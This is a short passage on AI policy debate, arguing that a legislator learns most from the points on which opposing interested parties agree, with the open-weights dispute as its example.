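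Every group in this dispute has something to gain, so disqualifying everyone with an interest would leave nobody to ask. A legislator can learn more from the points on which people with opposing interests agree. In the open-weights dispute, for example, the letter's signatories admitted that nobody can recall released weights, and Amodei agreed that open weights strengthen competition, at least for some uses. Neither side gained by saying so, which makes both statements safer to rely on than most of what the two sides said about each other.
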